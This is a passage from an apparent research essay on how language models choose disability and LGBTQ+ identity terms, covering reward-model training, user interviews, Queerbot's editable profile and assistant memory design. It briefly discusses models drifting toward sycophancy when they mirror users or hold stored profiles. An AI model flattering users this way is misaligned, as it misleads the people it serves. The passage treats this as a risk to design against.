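Matching keeps both forms in use, which may matter when a model writes thousands of leaflets and articles. But it would work badly for the woman with the transport letter, because she has already said which word she uses.

Instructing a finished model to use each form half the time would be simpler, but it probably wouldn't produce the same variety. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), models that had to choose evenly among several options gave the same option in more than 94% of calls. A model may be able to explain that autistic people disagree about which term to use and still use the same one in nearly every new chat. A developer who wanted an even split could have ordinary software pick the form at random and put it in the instructions.

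### Training a model to follow the user's word

Using what the user has said is more promising than matching the raters' average, but current reward models may not do this on their own. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) added information about a person's group to the prompts of open reward models, for example by stating the person's sex or telling the model to answer as a member of the group, and then compared the scores with that group's survey answers. The added information had little effect, and most reward models matched the groups better without it.

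That test was harder than following a self-description, because a person's sex or income is a weak clue to their opinion on a political question, while "I'm autistic" contains the word the model should use. The reward models were also those available in 2024, and their developers had probably not trained them for this purpose. The result is still a reason to train models directly to mirror users' terms rather than assume they will learn this from general preference data.

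One way to correct the bias would be to build the missing pairs and train on them. Half the prompts would contain "I'm autistic" and half "I'm a person with autism". Each prompt would come with two answers that differed only in the term, and raters would choose the better one for that user. If raters usually chose the matching form, neither form would win overall. A reward model that didn't use the user's wording could then do no better than chance, so training would push it to use that wording. Because the two answers in each pair would be equally clear, raters' preference for clarity would not favour either term.

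The pairs should cover several conditions and identities, and the developer should hold some out for testing. A model trained with "autistic" and "diabetic" should also use "epileptic" for a user who calls herself that. If it doesn't, it has memorised particular words without learning to use each user's own term. Tests of this kind are rare. When Ovalle and colleagues reviewed the documents of 15 leading model families, only those for Anthropic's Claude models described checking for bias on preference data held out from training.

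Raters would also need cases where repeating the user's word is the wrong choice, such as "I hate how fat I am" or a question that treats electrosensitivity as an established explanation. Without these cases, a reward model could learn to always score repetition higher, moving it closer to the sycophancy that critics of mirroring fear.

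## Interviews with users and the problem of remembered terms

Training a model to use each person's own word for their identity is worth the effort only if people notice and mind when it uses a different one. The most direct evidence comes from interviews, focus groups and design workshops with disabled and LGBTQ+ people. Most of these studies covered many topics besides terms, so they contain only a few remarks about particular words.

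### What disabled people disliked about older models

*I wouldn't say offensive but* (Gadiraju, Kane and colleagues, 2023) reports on 19 online focus groups with 56 disabled adults, usually three at a time. Each group gave a chatbot prompts such as "Tell me a story about a person with disabilities doing their job" and discussed the replies. Participants seldom called the stories offensive, but they objected that disabled characters were sad or helpless, that non-disabled strangers kept rescuing them, and that the chatbot kept mentioning wheelchairs.

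Some complaints were about the chatbot's vocabulary. When describing blind characters, it wrote "stick" instead of "white cane" and "their dog" instead of "service dog". These are mistakes rather than contested terms, but participants took the vague wording as a sign that the chatbot knew little about disability. A user who writes "autistic" and reads "with autism" in the reply might draw a similar conclusion.

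Participants also found it tiring to ask several follow-up questions before getting a useful answer. Some suggested that the chatbot should question them instead, which they thought would be less work than rewording their prompts. This supports having the chatbot ask about a term once, but it supports asking in every new chat less strongly, since the participants used the chatbot for only one session.

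Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2025), in *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, studied how well models explain what is wrong with a remark. They had 130 disabled people, 60 non-disabled people and four language models rate 200 social media comments for ableism, and asked the models to give reasons. Another 40 disabled people judged a sample of the models' explanations. Many found them generic, clinical or condescending, and one described them as "condemnation with no explanation".

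Length may explain some of this. Disabled people's explanations averaged 35 words and GPT-4's averaged only 12, which leaves little room for history or examples. But the models also made mistakes that length cannot explain. One comment said that "midget" is a slur that hurts people with dwarfism. On a ten-point scale for ableism, disabled raters gave it an average of 1.33, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave it 6.6 and Llama 3.1 gave it 6.0. The comment mentions the word without calling anyone by it, and the models seem to have missed the difference.

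### Corrections from people and from GPT-4o

More recent work shows that disabled people can like a model's advice on wording. For *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI*, Smith, Chilton and Bragg (2026) had GPT-4o write seven short stories, each about a character with a different kind of disability. They asked 110 disabled people to mark ableist phrases in a story about their own kind of disability, explain the problem and write a correction. The researchers combined these answers into one set of notes per story, and GPT-4o wrote its own set. Another 106 disabled people then judged both sets, believing that an AI had written both.

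These judges agreed with each set of notes about 72% of the time. Overall, 43.9% preferred GPT-4o's notes, 23.4% preferred the human ones and 32.7% had no preference. They liked GPT-4o's notes for being clear and consistent, and the human notes for their feeling and grounding in experience.

The comparison was a little unfair to the human participants. The researchers merged several participants' comments into each set of human notes, keeping the original wording where they could and including conflicting views. GPT-4o wrote the first drafts of the merged explanations. The merged notes were likely to read worse than a single model's prose, and some judges did complain that the human notes were wordy and that the corrections did not match the explanations.

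In the human notes, participants also objected to "a talented software engineer with autism", on the grounds that person-first wording goes against the community's preferences. Only 15 to 18 people worked on each story, and a phrase could enter the notes if two of them flagged it for similar reasons, so the objection may come from as few as two people. A writing tool that followed it would correct an engineer who describes herself as having autism.

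Some judges resisted this kind of rule. One in the deaf group wrote, "Stop trying to force people to use one set of 'acceptable' language". Another complained that GPT-4o's edits had removed a character's deafness from the story, so leaving out a label can also offend. Participants asked for several possible corrections instead of one, and for notes explaining that people disagree. All of them had a degree and some training in diversity or disability issues, so other disabled people may react differently to being corrected.

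*DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026) describes a test of models that a Microsoft team built with disabled people. More than 100 took part in five workshops that helped shape a list of harms, and disabled contributors could veto any category that seemed meaningless to them. The team gave 175 prompts to Llama 4 Maverick, Grok-3 and Phi-4. Two of four annotators with experience of disability judged each of the 525 answers.

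Eighteen of the prompts contained contested disability terms. Kim and colleagues report that 18.8% of answers to terminology prompts were harmful, although annotators had rated the prompts themselves as mild. That is about ten harmful answers out of at most 54. The rate for the whole test was similar, at 17.5% where both annotators agreed and 23.6% after another person settled disagreements, so the result does not show that questions with contested terms are riskier than other questions about disability.

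The annotators' judgments about geography are more useful. They considered nine of the 18 prompts relevant only to certain regions, and disagreed about the scope of three more. Kim and colleagues give the example of "handicapped", which is offensive in English although French governments use the equivalent word. Someone who writes to a chatbot in both languages may want a different term in each, in which case a single stored preference would be wrong for one of the languages.

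### A chatbot that shows users their profile

A product that remembers a user's terms can also let the user see and change them. *Surfacing and Applying Meaning* (Chen, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot of this kind, Queerbot, which the researchers built with LGBTQ+ people in Taiwan. They interviewed ten people and held design workshops with eight, two of whom had also been interviewed. Another 11 people tried the chatbot in five group sessions. Nobody in the study was older than 31, and most were students.

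Queerbot has a list, headed "What we know about you", of short statements about the user's identity, preferences, opinions and values. Each statement starts with a confidence score of 2, which later conversations can raise or lower. The software removes a statement if its score reaches 0. After each conversation, a software agent updates the list and the user sees a summary of the changes. In the trial, participants also checked the statements, deleted wrong ones and added their own.

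Participants generally preferred descriptive sentences to labels and often found single nouns too narrow, though one accepted that "I still need to give myself some labels" to live in today's society. A sentence can also record where a term applies, so "calls herself queer with friends but not at work" would help a model much more than "queer".

Queerbot's scoring could make an old word hard to remove. One of the ten interviewees had identified as gay, began a relationship with a trans man, read about other identities and now identifies as pansexual. Suppose a chatbot had raised his score for "gay" to 8 over many chats. If each later conversation lowered the score by one point, removing the word would take eight more conversations. The agent might revise the statement sooner, or the user might delete it if he thought to look. The score would also measure only the chatbot's confidence that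 he is gay, not whether he wants to hear the word.

Participants valued being able to see and correct what the chatbot had recorded, but each session lasted less than two hours. The researchers also built the profiles from journal entries and posts that participants sent beforehand. The trial cannot show whether people would still be checking a profile after a year, when an outdated word is more likely to cause trouble.

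### Memory in everyday use

For *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 disabled adults in the United States over Zoom for about an hour each. Participants used assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini at least twice a week, or had done so before cutting down. Taheri conducted all the interviews and told participants about her own disability.

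Seven participants welcomed memory because it saved them from explaining themselves repeatedly. A blind participant said, "I don't want to keep reminding ChatGPT that I can't see." For people who type slowly, repeating a correction takes effort as well as patience.

But stored details also turned up where they did not belong. After one participant mentioned that caregivers prepare things in the morning, the assistant advised having caregivers loosen the cap every time it suggested drinking water before bed. Another participant did research for clients, and the assistant recorded this participant as working for organisations where they had never worked. If an assistant can confuse a user with a client, it could also apply the client's identity term to the user.

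Assistants did not always use the facts they remembered. Five participants described assistants that ignored a physical limitation the user had stated, for example by telling a wheelchair user to get up and take a walk. An assistant could ignore a stored preference for the term "autistic" in the same way.

Only one of the reported incidents was about the wording of an identity, and it did not involve memory. A writing assistant suggested changing an author's biography from "with" multiple sclerosis to "despite having" it. The author, who is proud to be disabled, objected that this made the condition sound like "an obstacle to what I have achieved". Both versions are person-first, so a test that only counted person-first and identity-first phrases would not have detected the change.

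Participants often avoided choosing a term. When asked what they had told an assistant about their disability, six of the 12 first described an instruction rather than a diagnosis. One participant tells the assistant that they use a screen reader and asks it to leave out asterisks. The assistant can store and follow that request without choosing a term for the participant.

Taheri also suggested several kinds of control. Eight participants discussed a setting on each message that would tell the assistant whether to remember it, and four rejected the idea. One said that nobody can know in advance when a detail will be relevant: "Can you define when those occur? I can't define that." Five discussed being able to see what the assistant had stored and where a remembered detail came from, and all five liked the idea. They were mostly reacting to the interviewer's proposals, so some may have agreed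 out of politeness.

### How common the complaints are

Twelve interviews can show that a problem exists and how it feels, but they say very little about how many users have it. Even if the researchers had picked participants at random and everyone affected had spoken up, a small sample could easily miss a common complaint:

chance that nobody mentions it = (1 − share of users affected)^(number of people interviewed)

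If 5% of users had seen an assistant bring back a word they had dropped, there would be a 54% chance that none of the 12 participants mentioned it. A complaint from one participant is equally hard to interpret, because the observed rate is about 8% but the true rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 38%.

The real uncertainty is greater because Taheri and colleagues did not choose people at random. They recruited through disability organisations and online groups, and gave priority to some people who had reduced their use of AI. Those people may have had more complaints. Most participants were experienced with technology and may have noticed errors that others would miss. Taheri and colleagues warn that their counts do not measure prevalence.

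Records of what products store avoid some of these problems. Taheri and colleagues cite an analysis of 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users. The system had created 96% of the entries without being asked, and 35% of the users had health information in memory. This suggests that many people have sensitive entries they never asked for, but it doesn't show how often those entries cause trouble. Researchers could study that by examining users' chats, with permission, and counting how often a stored term appears in a text where the user did not want it.

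### Forgetting, remembering and asking again

Suppose the woman with the transport letter tells the model, "Please say 'autistic', not 'with autism'." If the product stores nothing, her next chat starts from the model's default and she may have to correct it again. If she starts two chats a week that mention autism and the default is always wrong, she will correct it about a hundred times a year.

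If the product stores her preference, the entry might read "User is autistic and prefers identity-first language", which records a fact about her as well as a rule about wording. When she asks for an email to her manager about a late report, the model might begin with "As an autistic employee", using the word she prefers in an email where she didn't want her autism mentioned. Something similar happened to Taheri, whose assistant put a stored fact about her typing speed into unrelated emails.

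A conditional entry would be better: "If a text needs to mention the user's autism, write 'autistic'. Otherwise do not bring it up." This keeps the wording rule but limits the use of the fact. It should also make the model less likely to change its advice, which matters because stored profiles can make models more sycophantic.

A conditional entry can still become outdated. People rarely announce that they have dropped a word; they start using another one or stop mentioning the subject. A man who called himself an addict in his first year of recovery may later avoid the word, while his assistant keeps putting it in his letters even if he no longer remembers asking for it.

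A product could store a user's term for use in every chat, store it for use in only one setting (such as a folder for benefits paperwork), or ask again when the question comes up. The table compares these options for the woman who wants the term "autistic", assuming the model follows what it has stored.

| | New chat about a bus pass | Email to her manager | After she has dropped the word |
|---|---|---|---|
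| Store it for every chat | Uses "autistic" with no effort from her | May disclose her autism unless the entry forbids it | Brings the old word back until someone changes the entry |
| Store it for one setting | Uses "autistic" if she opens the chat in that folder | Leaves autism out | Keeps the old word in that folder only |
| Ask again | Uses "autistic" after she answers | No reason to ask, since the email needs no label | Learns the new word if it asks |

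Mistakes are easier to fix when a term is stored for only one setting. One of Taheri's participants already kept separate accounts for work and personal life, and explained that "untangling the overlap is harder than instructing them on something new". OpenAI's October 2026 rules on memory, as KIberblick summarises them, take a similar approach. But somebody has to define the settings, and another participant thought that controls over what carries across sessions would probably be overwhelming.

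None of the 12 participants suggested that the assistant ask about disability. One would have answered if the assistant had asked, but another was uncomfortable with questions that build a profile. Asking about a word the user has already chosen is less intrusive than asking whether she has a disability. A question like "Should this letter still say 'autistic'?" takes a second to answer and makes sense before an important document or after a long gap, but asking it in every chat would become as much of a chore for the user as correcting the model.

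The model can also state its assumption without stopping to ask. One participant wanted the assistant to say when it was drawing on something from an earlier chat, and why. After drafting the letter, the model could add, "I used 'autistic' because you asked for it in March." The user can ignore the note unless the word needs changing. The note should stay outside the letter, and the product should let the user easily correct the stored entry from the note.

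Assistants should store reclaimed slurs more narrowly. Jo's "dyke" belongs in her website bio, and an assistant could save it with that document without treating it as a general preference. The assistant should also consider that other people may use the account, since one of Taheri's participants uses a sibling's paid subscription. If Jo later asks for a cover letter for a carpentry job, the model can describe her work without the word, and she can add it if she wants.
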